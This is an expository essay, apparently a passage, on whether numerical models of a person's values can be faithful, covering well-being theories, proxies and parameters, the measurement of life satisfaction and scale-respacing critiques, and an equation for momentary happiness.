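# Can a model of a person's values be faithful to the person?

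## What a model of a person's values is, and what it could be faithful to

A model of a person's values is a representation, usually numerical, of what matters to that person. It takes in information such as her answers to a questionnaire, her past choices or the transcript of an interview, and produces a score, a ranking or a prediction. Economists, psychologists, doctors and computer scientists build such models for purposes ranging from comparing happiness across countries to choosing a treatment for a patient who can no longer speak. Whether a model captures what the person really wants depends on what "really wants" means, and people use the phrase in several senses.

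Ruth is 46 and runs a laboratory in the town where she grew up. Most evenings she sees her father, who is 81 and getting frail. A firm four hundred miles away offers her a job at nearly twice her salary and asks her to decide by Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses almost the same case as an example of how people weigh one part of their own good against another.

Someone who asks what Ruth wants may be asking what she will choose, which will be known on Friday. They may instead be asking which option she would endorse on reflection, after a few quiet weeks in which she has visited the new town and talked to her brother. Her choice and her considered judgement can differ for ordinary reasons, such as the deadline, a charming recruiter, or the fact that the salary was the only number in the letter. They may also be asking how she will feel on weekday evenings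 in a rented flat, or when the phone rings late. Another question is what is good for her. Philosophers call this her well-being, meaning what is good for her in itself, as opposed to what is useful to her or good for others. Staying might be good for her father, and might even be her duty, without being good for Ruth.

The four answers can differ. Ruth could accept on Friday, wish on reflection that she had refused, feel content by spring, and still, on some views, be worse off because she missed her father's last good year.

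Each of the four is a possible target, meaning the thing about a person that a model's makers want it to match. A model is faithful if it matches a stated target closely enough for a stated use. Unless both the target and the use are stated, "faithful" has no definite meaning. For example, a model that accurately predicts how people answer job offers may be faithful to their choices but worthless as a guide to their feelings a year later.

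### Proxies and parameters

Most of what matters here is out of reach of direct measurement, so modellers use proxies. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something that nobody measures directly. Suppose Ruth's brother, trying to help, scores each job by a rule:

value = *a* × salary + *b* × evenings with her father per month

The evenings are a proxy for closeness. The weights *a* and *b* are parameters, numbers that the modeller sets by hand or fits to data. The proxy and the parameters can be wrong independently. If *b* is too low, more information about Ruth may correct it. But if the evenings are mostly spent in front of the television, and she treasures the long Sunday walk, then the proxy is bad and no value of *b* will fix the rule.

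People also use proxies when they judge their own experiences. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes a study of colonoscopy patients in a Toronto hospital, who reported their discomfort every sixty seconds and afterwards rated the total pain. The ratings correlated with the average of the worst moment and the final moments (0.67) but hardly at all with the length of the procedure (0.03), although the length varied a good deal around its mean of 23 minutes. In a further trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was unpleasant, but for many patients it was milder than what came just before, and this group remembered the procedure as less bad than the other group did. In the paper's interpretation, the patients had put together a representative moment and used it as a proxy for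 the whole episode.

"How she will feel" can mean her feelings as they occur or as she later remembers them, and a score faithful to one can rank two episodes in the opposite order from a score faithful to the other. People don't favor the remembered version on reflection either, because they agree that an episode's duration matters when researchers draw their attention to it.

### What a model may leave out

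The brother's rule omits nearly everything about Ruth, including her colleagues, her knees, and her quarrel with her father in 2009. Every model omits things, so an omission counts against a model only if the missing part matters for the model's use.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, develops this idea for scientific models in general. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is true. Parker proposes asking instead whether it is adequate for a purpose, in one of two senses. A model is adequate in a particular instance if the person using it achieves her purpose, even if she would often fail in similar cases. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way in similar circumstances are very likely to achieve their purpose. This distinction creates a problem for a model of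 one person, because Ruth faces this decision once and cares about that single instance, but anyone who tests the model beforehand can test it only on other people or on her other decisions.

Parker treats adequacy as a relation between a model and its target, user, method, background circumstances and goal, taken together. A more realistic model can therefore be worse, for instance when its equations are so complicated that the user can no longer see the explanation in them. The same omission can also leave a model adequate for one user and inadequate for another. Suppose a recruiter has three hundred offers outstanding and wants to know roughly how many candidates will accept. A model that contains only salary, distance and age may be adequate for her, since its errors about individuals can cancel out. But if Ruth consults the same model about herself, it lacks the one consideration she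 is in doubt about.

Modellers sometimes leave things out on purpose. Parker's example is a scientist who removes a known causal process from a computer model to see how much that process contributes. Ruth's brother could do the same by setting *b* to zero. If the ranking of the two jobs flips, the decision depends on the father, at least under the rule. That may be worth knowing even if nobody believes the rule's totals.

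Evidence of adequacy is harder to get. Past success is weak evidence when the new use differs from the old one. For example, a model that simulates how a pollutant spreads over simple terrain may fail near a reactor in the hills. For some purposes, nobody can run a direct test. Climate scientists project the consequences of several emission scenarios, of which at most one will happen. Similarly, Ruth will live at most one of the two lives, so no observation will ever show how she would have felt in the other. Predictions of her choice can be tested against what she chooses, which probably partly explains why modellers so often prefer choice as a target.

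Parker's test also assumes that somebody knows the purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that the test can stop being useful when the people who use the data are not those who generated them. People reuse data about human lives in much the same way. One team writes a survey question to compare regions, and years later another team uses the answers to model individuals.

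Whether an omission from a model is a fault can depend on what the model is for. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a Model of Human Values*, listed criteria for modelling one person's values. The first was usefulness for building safe AI systems, and the rest are arguably special cases of it. Two of the criteria require the model to represent things that a simple scoring rule lacks. One is inner conflict, such as that of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. The other is change in a person's values, so that a system could warn her about a choice she would later regret. A model of Ruth's present values may be enough to predict what she does on Friday, but a system meant to warn her about regret also needs to represent how her values might change.

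### Three theories of what is good for a person

We need a theory of well-being to infer what is good for Ruth from any instrument's results. Philosophers usually divide these theories into three kinds, a division that comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this division but still treats it as the standard one.

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, which makes feelings the decisive target. The total of pleasant and unpleasant moments in each of Ruth's possible lives would settle which was better for her, and her choices and judgements would matter only as causes of those feelings or as evidence about them. In its simplest form, the theory counts only the intensity and duration of pleasure. It then implies that an oyster's life of very faint pleasure, if it went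 on long enough, would be better than eighty rich human years, which many people refuse to accept. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, but his critics reply that this introduces a value other than pleasantness. Many also deny that a perfectly simulated life would be as good for someone as a real one, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism on that ground alone.

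Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels anything when it happens. If Ruth wants her father to have kind care, his getting it makes her life go better even on days when she hears nothing of it. Since choices reveal desires, choice at first seems to be the decisive target for a model of her values, but Parfit's example of a drug raises a problem. The drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, and it is free and always available. If each satisfied craving adds to well-being, a person would be better off addicted. Desire theorists can answer by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, but this doesn't deal with the case of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk over becoming a cook or a gardener, with no idea what either life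 is like. To handle his case, they turn to what a person would want if she were informed, which moves the decisive target from choice to something much nearer reflection. An older objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that desire theories get the order of explanation wrong, because people want things because they think them good.

On an objective list theory, certain things are good for a person and others bad, and the list does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Friendship and knowledge are common entries. Some defenders explain the list by human nature, others by basic needs, and others leave it unexplained. On this view, none of Ruth's choice, feelings or reflective verdict settles by itself what is good for her. If close family ties are on the list, she loses something by moving, however cheerful she is in the new flat, and a modeller has to represent those ties directly.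 The standard objection is that the theory is élitist, since it credits people with goods they neither enjoy nor want. A hybrid version meets this objection by counting the listed goods only when the person enjoys or wants them, so a model of it needs at least two targets at once. A list theorist can also include autonomy, so that living by her own informed judgement is part of what is good for Ruth. No theory of well-being is enough by itself to justify overruling her.

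### From Bentham's ledger to software

Jeremy Bentham wanted legislators to treat pleasures and pains as quantities. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he held that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, one also considers its fecundity (the chance that more of the same will follow), its purity (the chance that the opposite will not) and its extent (the number of people affected). One sums the pleasures and pains for each person concerned, finds the balance, and then combines the balances for everyone. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every judgement, but he thought it should be kept in view as a standard.

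He pointed to land as proof that people already reckon this way. Land is worth more the longer a person will hold it, the more certain they are to get it and the sooner they will get it. But he conceded that nobody considers how intense the pleasures it brings will be, because that depends on how each person uses it. So his own example of how people value things leaves out the part that differs most from person to person.

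In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect psychophysical machine "continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual". Its readings would agree with the person's own consciousness apart from random error. According to Colander (2007), in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, Edgeworth thought utility was directly measurable and looked to new work in "physio-psychology" for a way to measure it. *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how he modelled individuals as functions that included each person's capacity for pleasure, in the style of Gustav Fechner, a founder of the measurement of sensation. In present terms, that capacity is a parameter of the model, and the model is meant to be faithful to what the person feels at each moment.

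Chaigneau's *Edgeworth versus Fisher on utility measurement* recounts how Irving Fisher rejected Edgeworth's mental measurement in 1892. Most economists gradually settled for preferences, which choices reveal and which need only a ranking. Kahneman and colleagues identify two arguments behind this change. The first is that nobody can observe or measure feelings. The second is that nobody needs to, because rational people who care about their feelings will choose whatever feels best. Kahneman and colleagues answer the first by pointing out that reports of pain from electric shocks, or of pleasure from sugar solutions, vary in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. They answer the second with the example of a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which shocks him every time he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent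 between the toasters and his choices don't reveal the pain. The example is extreme, but it shows that even a complete record of someone's choices can leave out how those choices feel. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that feelings are the right standard where a separate value judgement makes them so, not in every case.

Computer scientists have recently taken up the project with a different target, which is what members of a group say they value when they discuss it. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represent a value as a branching diagram, with an abstract label such as "fairness" at the top and properties that a machine can check at the bottom. Their running example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any,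 which software can check by comparing requests with offers. Volunteers who supported older people found that definition unsuitable, since the older people mostly needed help and seldom gave it. For these volunteers, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the helpers. In both cases, the count is a proxy for what the group's members say they value.

Each entry in the diagram also has a parameter, a number for its importance, which people supply or a program learns from past behaviour. In the example, these numbers run from −1 (opposed) to 1. Osman and d'Inverno require them to be coherent, and in their example the importance of a general value is the simple average of the importance of the more specific values beneath it. Someone who gives one specific value 1 and its neighbour −1 gets an average of 0, the same as someone who cares about neither, so anyone who looks only at the general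 value will mistake conflict for indifference. Osman and d'Inverno grant that people are not always coherent, and hope that software can help them become more so. That may be a reasonable aim if the target is Ruth's judgement after reflection, but a coherent model would be a poor description of her on Thursday night.

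## The life-satisfaction question: a life as a number from 0 to 10

Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to answer the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" with a whole number from 0 to 10. Other surveys vary the wording and the scale. The British Household Panel Survey offered seven boxes, from "not satisfied at all" to "completely satisfied", and the General Social Survey in the United States asks whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Governments publish the averages, and the UK Treasury has issued guidance on using such answers in weighing the costs and benefits of a policy.

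Suppose Ruth answers 7. A model of a person can hardly be smaller than one question and one number. Ruth does the weighing that her brother tried to do with *a* and *b*, so nobody else can get the weights wrong, but they are also hidden from everyone else. The natural target is her considered judgement of her life as a whole, although she may not think very carefully before giving a stranger a quick answer. Social scientists and policymakers increasingly treat the answer as the best measure of well-being. The philosopher Michael Plant points out in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that the theory behind this practice, that well-being simply is satisfaction with one's life, barely features in philosophers' discussions.

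### What an average takes for granted

A scale is ordinal if its numbers only put things in order, like places in a race, where second place may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind first. It is cardinal if equal gaps between the numbers stand for equal gaps in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. An average is only meaningful on a cardinal scale, so a team's average finishing place doesn't measure how fast the team ran.

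Anyone who averages life-satisfaction answers assumes that the step from 3 to 4 represents the same increase in satisfaction as the step from 7 to 8. They also assume that Ruth's 7 means the same as her brother's 7, and the same as her own 7 in five years. *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (Plant, 2020) compares the answers to measuring sticks. A stick may be bent, two people may hold sticks of different lengths, and one person's stick may grow or shrink over the years.

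All this assumes that satisfaction comes in amounts. Plant thinks introspection shows that happiness does, because it makes sense to say that a bath of sulphuric acid would feel at least twice as bad as a stubbed toe. That seems right for pain, but it is less obvious for a judgement about a whole life, which has to take in a job, a father and bad knees.

Which of two groups has the higher average satisfaction can depend on whether the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose the two people in group A both answer 6, and the two in group B answer 3 and 8. If the steps are equal, group A has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But if each step above 6 stands for three times as much satisfaction as a step below it, the 8 counts as 6 + 2 × 3 = 12, and the same answers give group B the higher average, 7.5 to 6.

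Respacing the scale can change which group has the higher average because group B has both the lowest answer and the highest. If its members had answered 3 and 6, no respacing could have put them ahead. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) gives the general test, which compares the shares of the two groups that answered at or below each point on the scale. If one group has the larger share at every point, it has the lower average however the steps are spaced. In the example, half of group B and none of group A answered 3 or lower, but all of group A and only half of group B answered 6 or lower. Neither group has the larger share at both points, so which one has the higher average depends on the spacing.

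### Bond and Lang's result

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that real surveys are nearly always like the example. They conclude that the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without further assumptions are unlikely ever to hold. On their account, happiness varies continuously, and each box on the form covers a range of it. A person ticks "very happy" once her happiness passes some threshold of her own. The analyst sees only the share of people in each box and has to assume something about how happiness varies inside the boxes.

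The usual assumption is that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, the normal distribution. The shares in the boxes then give an estimate of the group's mean, μ, and of its spread, σ. Suppose group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the larger spread. If happiness has only an order, an analyst may replace every person's value *x* with e^(*cx*), where *c* is any positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The new mean of a group is

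e^(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2)

so a larger spread now raises the mean, and its contribution grows with the square of *c*. The two groups draw level at

*c* = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

and group 2 leads for any larger *c*. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, the analyst can stretch the bottom of the scale instead, with −e^(−*cx*), and get the same kind of reversal. Only exactly equal spreads prevent it, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal.

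In the online appendix to the article, Bond and Lang (2018) apply this to data from the British Household Panel Survey. Married men had an estimated mean of 5.395 and men who had never married 5.264, but the single men's answers were more spread out, with σ² at 5.788 against 4.970. The formula gives *c* = 0.262/0.818, or about 0.32. If the scale is stretched beyond that modest amount, single men are happier on average. At that point their happiness is still less lopsided than the distribution of income in the United States, which Bond and Lang use as a yardstick along with the even more lopsided distribution of wealth. For women, the same reversal requires an extreme stretch of the bottom of the scale, after which roughly 99.9 per cent of married women would be happier than the married women's average.

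The appendix treats nine well-known findings in this way.

| Finding under the usual assumption | What respacing does to it |
|---|---|
| Americans grew richer from 1973 to 2006 but no happier (the Easterlin paradox) | A moderate stretch of the bottom makes happiness rise with income; the rise is statistically significant once happiness is slightly more lopsided than US incomes |
| Happiness is U-shaped over the life course | Among European men, Italy and the Netherlands lose the U when the bottom is stretched; Spain, France, Ireland and Portugal change little |
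| A point of unemployment does 1.7 times the harm of a point of inflation | A slight stretch of the top makes the two equal |
| Some countries are happier than others | Nigeria can come first or last among 59 countries; Iraq never leaves the bottom ten |
| Vouchers for moving out of poor neighbourhoods made US families happier | A stretch of the top removes the gap, with happiness less lopsided than US incomes |
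| Married people are happier than single people | A modest stretch reverses this for men, only an extreme one for women |
| People living with children are less happy | A stretch of the bottom reverses this, with happiness about as lopsided as US wealth |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | A mild stretch of the bottom makes the trend statistically insignificant; reversing it takes an extreme one |
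| Disabled people are less satisfied | Reversal takes a stretch of the top far beyond the lopsidedness of US wealth |

Some findings are less fragile than others, as Bond and Lang acknowledge. They say they can readily believe that disabled people are less happy on average under a broad range of spacings.

They also interpret the respacing in moral terms. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives more weight to the least happy people, which makes unemployment look worse, probably because many unemployed people are near the bottom. Stretching the top gives more weight to the happiest people, who mostly have secure jobs. So anyone who averages the raw answers is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much weight to give to misery.

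Plant objects that Bond and Lang offer no evidence that anyone uses the scale in these ways. He also takes their argument to depend on people in the top box who might be hundreds or thousands of times happier than everyone else. This second objection misreads their argument. Bond and Lang (2016), in a draft of the article, had already set aside the argument Plant describes as trite. Their own argument starts from the share of people in each box, which indicates that one group's happiness is more spread out than the other's.

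The first objection is better, but it works only if there is a fact about how much more satisfied one person is than another. Evidence about how people use the scale can then rule out some of the spacings. But if satisfaction has only an order, every spacing is equally good, and no evidence could favor one over another. Bond and Lang describe happiness as ordinal, but say their argument also holds if a true scale exists and nobody knows it.

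### How people space the numbers

Plant argues that respondents would use equal steps because they want to be understood and cannot consult one another about what the numbers mean. They are like two strangers who have to meet in New York without having agreed on a time or place. When the economist Thomas Schelling gave his students that problem, the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station, because each stranger could expect the other to think of it. Equal steps are the obvious choice on a 0-to-10 scale, since people know them from weights, heights and incomes. Someone who made each step double the one before could not expect anyone to guess it. Plant suggests that people set the ends of the scale at the least and most happy that anyone actually gets.

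The argument is plausible for the steps between numbers but weaker for the ends of the scale. Plant himself mentions that people might instead take the best and worst moments of their own lives as 10 and 0. The scale would then cover a smaller range for someone with a sheltered life than for someone who has been through a war.

Some evidence comes from how people rate their height, which can be measured. The economist Andrew Oswald asked people to mark their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall". Their marks correlated with their measured height at 0.8, and the relationship was close to a straight line. In another experiment that Plant cites, Bernard van Praag asked people to place six labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and they spaced the labels roughly evenly.

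Kaiser and Lepinteur went further and estimated how unequal the steps are, using four methods with 1,268 adults in the United Kingdom. In the first, half of the participants answered the usual life-satisfaction question, and the other half answered it after being told to treat all the steps as equal. A difference between the two groups' answers would mean that the first group's steps were unequal. The second and third methods compared participants' ratings of their own height and weight, from 0 to 10, with the actual figures they gave later. In the fourth, the researchers explained to those who had not been given the instruction that people may space the numbers unevenly, and asked them to show their own spacing with sliders.

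Kaiser and Lepinteur compare the results using a number they call the cost, *C*. It is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value. *C* is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step contains all the difference. The four methods gave values between 0.105 and 0.151, so they call spacings with *C* up to 0.15 plausible and those with *C* above 0.30 unlikely.

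On this measure, tripling the steps in the example above has a cost of about 0.18, slightly above the plausible range. But group A's lead already disappears if each step above 6 counts one and a half times as much as a step below. The groups then tie at 6, and the cost is only about 0.07.

The methods found similar amounts of unevenness, but in different places. The instruction experiment suggested that the steps at the bottom of the scale are slightly wider than the rest, while the height ratings suggested that the steps at the top are, so an analyst would not know which way to correct for the unevenness. In the slider task, 42 per cent of the people who passed a comprehension test said that their steps were equal, 30 per cent drew their own pattern, and the rest chose one of the ready-made curves. These shares are only suggestive, because people may not know how they use a scale before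 they are given the sliders. Still, they give little support to the idea that everyone uses the scale in the same way.

### Which published findings survive

Once they had a range of plausible spacings, Kaiser and Lepinteur checked how many published results depend on equal steps. In thirty leading economics journals, they found 97 studies published since 2010 that used life satisfaction or something similar as an outcome, and they could reproduce 72 of them. These 72 contained 1,601 regressions and 28,513 estimates of how some factor is associated with satisfaction. For each estimate, they looked for the least uneven spacing that would reverse its direction, so that a factor associated with more satisfaction became associated with less.

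If any spacing is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates could be reversed. If only plausible spacings are allowed, the figure falls to 18 per cent. Most of the estimates are for background variables that the original articles never printed, and many of those were already close to zero. Plausible spacings reversed almost none of the estimates that the articles discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate so far from zero less than one time in twenty. Estimates from natural experiments, such as a reform that affected some regions and not others, were also harder to reverse than most.

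This is a substantial answer to Bond and Lang, though it rests on an assumption that they would question. Kaiser and Lepinteur change the numbers assigned to the boxes, whereas Bond and Lang also worry about differences in satisfaction among people who choose the same box. To check whether those differences matter, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked their participants where within the chosen box they stood, and the finer answers led to nearly the same estimates. Three other datasets gave similar results, with two clear exceptions among 42 estimates. But participants also gave the finer answer on a line with two ends, so it cannot show whether some of the people at the very top are much more satisfied than the line lets them report.

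An estimate's statistical significance is less secure than its direction. With a plausible spacing between the points on the scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur could make 8 per cent of the significant estimates insignificant and 30 per cent of the insignificant ones significant. Most of the estimates that lost significance had only just met the 5 per cent threshold.

Relative sizes hold up much less well. Economists often estimate how much money would make up for a misfortune by dividing its effect on satisfaction by the effect of income. Nine of the studies included both unemployment and household income. In regressions that compare different people, if the steps are equal, becoming unemployed lowers satisfaction by as much as losing about nine-tenths of one's household income. Within the plausible range, the equivalent loss runs from about 73 to 96 per cent. Many economists prefer regressions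 that compare the same people at different times, because these remove stable differences in personality. In those regressions, the equivalent loss runs from 96 per cent to about 99.99 per cent, which would leave a household on £40,000 with about £4.

In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, a later version of his argument, Plant grants that the scale's steps may be somewhat uneven but argues that few, if any, practical conclusions would need revision. Kaiser and Lepinteur's results largely support him on what goes with more or less satisfaction, but not on how much money a misfortune is worth, which is what a treasury needs to know.

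An economist who distrusts happiness scores for this reason should also distrust many other questionnaires. Kaiser and Lepinteur ran the same test on 14 articles that used rating scales for other things. With any spacing allowed, they could reverse 77 per cent of the estimates for attitudes to risk and 58 per cent of those for trust, compared with 41 per cent for well-being in journals of the same rank.

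### Scores and later actions

Another way to find out whether the numbers carry information is to see what people do afterwards. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), which Kaiser and Lepinteur summarise, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald took people's satisfaction with their job, relationship, housing and health, and looked at who later changed jobs, divorced, moved house or went into hospital. In data from the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, the chance of these events was close to a straight-line function of the score.

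So the scores carry information. If Ruth's colleagues rate their jobs from 2 to 9, those near the bottom are more likely to leave. But the straight line shows that the steps are equal only if the chance of leaving rises evenly with real dissatisfaction, and it might not. People could put up with a great deal and then suddenly leave. Similarly, Bond and Lang point out that higher school test scores go with higher wages, although hardly anyone thinks each mark represents an equal amount of learning. They add that analysts may reach different conclusions depending on which outcome, such as suicide, they use to fix the scale.

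The study also covered satisfaction with parts of life. Ruth's rating of her job may help predict whether she takes the offer. But her 7 for life as a whole reflects her father as well as the laboratory, and could just as easily be a reason to stay.

### Whether one person's 7 is another's

Kaiser and Lepinteur assume throughout that all respondents use the scale in the same way, so their reassuring results don't cover cases where Danes and Italians, or Ruth and her father, mean different things by the same number.

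Differences of this kind matter little if they are random, because in a large sample the people who are generous with high numbers offset those who are sparing with them. They distort comparisons when a whole group is generous. Wherever a survey had at least four answer options, Bond and Lang tested whether one set of thresholds could fit all the groups, and they rejected this in every case. Three of the five countries that ranked happiest under the bell-curve assumption were among the ten where people needed the least happiness to call themselves "very happy". Qatar ranked eighth even though its people had the second-highest threshold.

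The tests assume that happiness in every group follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so a failure could also mean that this assumption is wrong. But it would be odd if people in 59 countries, answering in many languages, all had the same threshold for calling themselves "very happy".

One remedy is to have everyone rate the same short description of an imaginary person's life. If Danes give the description an 8 and Italians give it a 6, the gap presumably comes from how they use the numbers, and the analyst can adjust their ratings of their own lives accordingly. Angelini and colleagues applied this method to Danes and Italians in 2014. It works only if people understand the description in the same way and judge the imaginary life by the standard they use for their own. Benjamin and colleagues (2023) also try to adjust for differences in scale use, but they still assume that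 the steps between numbers are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur drop that assumption but still assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. They suggest that future work combine the two approaches.

Thresholds can also shift over time. Bond and Lang found that a single set of thresholds did not fit answers from different years within the same European countries. They suggest that such a shift might explain the decline in American women's reported happiness. As women's opportunities grew, they may have come to expect more before they called themselves happy.

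### Being wrong about one's own feelings

People have trouble putting their satisfaction into numbers, and some philosophers doubt that people even know how satisfied they are. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often mistaken about their own current experience, even when they attend to it carefully. In one of his examples, his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He looks inward and finds no anger, but she is right. Daniel Haybron raises a similar doubt about happiness. A person can stop noticing a refrigerator's whine and realise how unpleasant it was only when it stops, and Haybron thinks that a low, constant anxiety can escape notice in the same way. If Ruth has been tense since her father's first fall, she might leave this out of her 7 because she no longer notices it.

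One reply is that Ruth is being asked how satisfied she is with her life, not how she feels. She can judge her life good while being tense, much as she might be proud of a job that exhausts her. This defends the score as a measure of her judgement, but not as a stand-in for her feelings. Even the defence of the score as a measure of her judgement has a weakness, because on reflection she probably wouldn't endorse a judgement that overlooks years of tension.

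Another reply is based on patterns in the data. Unemployed people report less satisfaction, and people who report less satisfaction with their jobs leave them more often. These patterns would not appear if people had no idea how they were doing. Plant adds that people rarely skip happiness questions, about as rarely as they skip questions about whether they are married, which suggests that they don't find the happiness questions baffling. But Schwitzgebel's complaint is partly about people's confidence, and the patterns show only that people notice some differences. If nearly everyone in a noisy, hurried city were under the same strain without noticing it, the strain would not lower anyone's score relative to anyone else's, and correlations within the city would not reveal it.

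### Getting used to less

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has a different objection, which would hold even if people knew their own feelings perfectly. People who have lived with deprivation for a long time often stop hoping for what seems out of reach and take pleasure in small mercies. A landless labourer, or a wife with no say in her own household, might report as much satisfaction as someone with a far better life, and a government that relied on these scores would see no reason to help.

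Someone in that position could give a high score for several reasons. She may feel better than she did at first. She may feel as bad as ever but have lowered her standard for calling herself satisfied. Or she may have changed her view of what a good life is. The score is the same in each case, but her suffering has eased only in the first.

Evidence on disability suggests that some apparent adaptation is a change in thresholds. Bond and Lang studied people in the British Household Panel Survey who reported a disability at some point, and compared their answers in years with and without the disability. They rejected the hypothesis that the thresholds were the same in both. In the disabled years, people seemed to need less satisfaction to choose the highest answers, so the usual method would understate the harm of disability and overstate how far people adapt to it. The survey had too few people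 with long-term disabilities to track adaptation from year to year, and the estimate again depends on the bell curve.

Defenders of the scores can answer that adaptation is far from complete. Studies in Kaiser and Lepinteur's collection find that satisfaction falls after people are widowed, suffer violence or slip into poverty, and unemployment is associated with a score about 0.4 standard deviations lower. The scores would therefore still give a government plenty of reasons to act. This is a good answer for misfortunes that begin during a person's life, but Sen's examples are mostly people who have never known anything else, so they have no earlier score to compare.

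The rest of the disagreement is between theories of well-being. A hedonist can accept that someone whose feelings have truly adapted is no longer badly off, at least in that respect, while an objective list theorist will say that she still lacks education, or a say in her own life. Improving the survey question would not settle which of them is right.

### What a 7 supports

Suppose the people of Ruth's town average 7 and those of the town four hundred miles away average 6.6. If the samples are large, the gap is much bigger than chance would be likely to produce, and the two towns use the scale in the same way, this is fair evidence that people in her town judge their lives more favourably. Two towns that share a country and a language are a safer comparison than Nigeria and Sweden. The gap does not show that the other town would need a particular rise in income to catch up, or that people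 in Ruth's town feel better from hour to hour.

Her own 7 supports much less, because one person's odd spacing or careless answer has little effect on an average but can distort a single score. A reader can infer that Ruth places her life nearer to the top of her own scale than to the bottom, but can't reliably tell whether she is more satisfied than a colleague who says 6. A change in her own answers would be more informative, because that comparison doesn't depend on how other people use the scale. If she had said 7 every year and said 4 this spring, her brother would have good reason to ask her what was wrong.

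The 7 is also of limited use for Friday's decision because it rates the life she has now, with both her father and the laboratory in it, and doesn't show how much either contributes. The average score of people who moved away for better pay might give her a rough idea of how such moves turn out, if she could find enough who also had a frail parent at home. But those people chose to move, so they may already differ from her.

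## Emotions as numbers: an equation for happiness and software that reads faces

Ruth's 7 rates her life as a whole, and she might give the same answer on a cheerful evening and on a miserable one. Modeling how she feels from moment to moment requires ratings that change quickly and a record of the events that changed them. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) used a gambling game to collect both in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. Players repeatedly chose between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they answered "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a slider between "very unhappy" and "very happy". The researchers converted the slider's position to a number from 0 to 100 and looked for an equation to calculate these numbers from the events of the game.

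### The happiness equation

The equation they settled on is a baseline plus three running totals, in which old events count for less than new ones:

happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) CRⱼ + *w*₂ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) EVⱼ + *w*₃ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) RPEⱼ

Here *t* is the current round, and each Σ adds up the terms for rounds *j* = 1 to *t*. CR is the certain reward, the amount a player gets if she declines the gamble. EV is the expected value of a gamble she accepts, the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. RPE is the reward prediction error, or surprise, which is what she gets from the gamble minus EV. CR is zero in rounds when she gambles, and EV and RPE are zero in rounds when she doesn't.

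The remaining symbols are parameters, which the researchers fitted separately for each player. The baseline *w*₀ is a player's rating when no recent event is affecting it, and the other three weights convert money into points on the happiness scale. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast an event's effect fades. The average γ was 0.61, at which an event from five rounds ago has 0.61⁵, or about 8 per cent, of its original effect. With a γ of 0.8, 33 per cent of the effect remains, and with a γ of 0.4, 1 per cent does.

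Suppose, for illustration, that the weight on expectation is 0.4 and the weight on surprise is 0.6. A player accepts a gamble that pays 10 or nothing at even odds, and she wins. The expected value was 5 and the surprise is 5, so the win adds 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 to her happiness. If her chance of winning had been 90 per cent, the expected value would have been 9 and the surprise only 1, so the win would have added 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2. Losing lowers her happiness by 1 point at even odds and by 1.8 points at 90 per cent. She should still prefer the better odds, because surprises cancel out over many rounds and her happiness rises by an average of 3.6 per round, compared with 2 at even odds. Every gamble in the laboratory had even odds and only the amounts varied, so the 90 per cent gamble is an extrapolation.

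If *R* is the amount she receives from a gamble, the same sum can be written as

0.4 × EV + 0.6 × (*R* − EV) = 0.6 × *R* − 0.2 × EV

For any given result, a higher expectation makes her less happy, because the weight on surprise is larger than the weight on expectation, as it was on average in the experiments. If the two weights were equal, EV would cancel out and only the rewards would matter.

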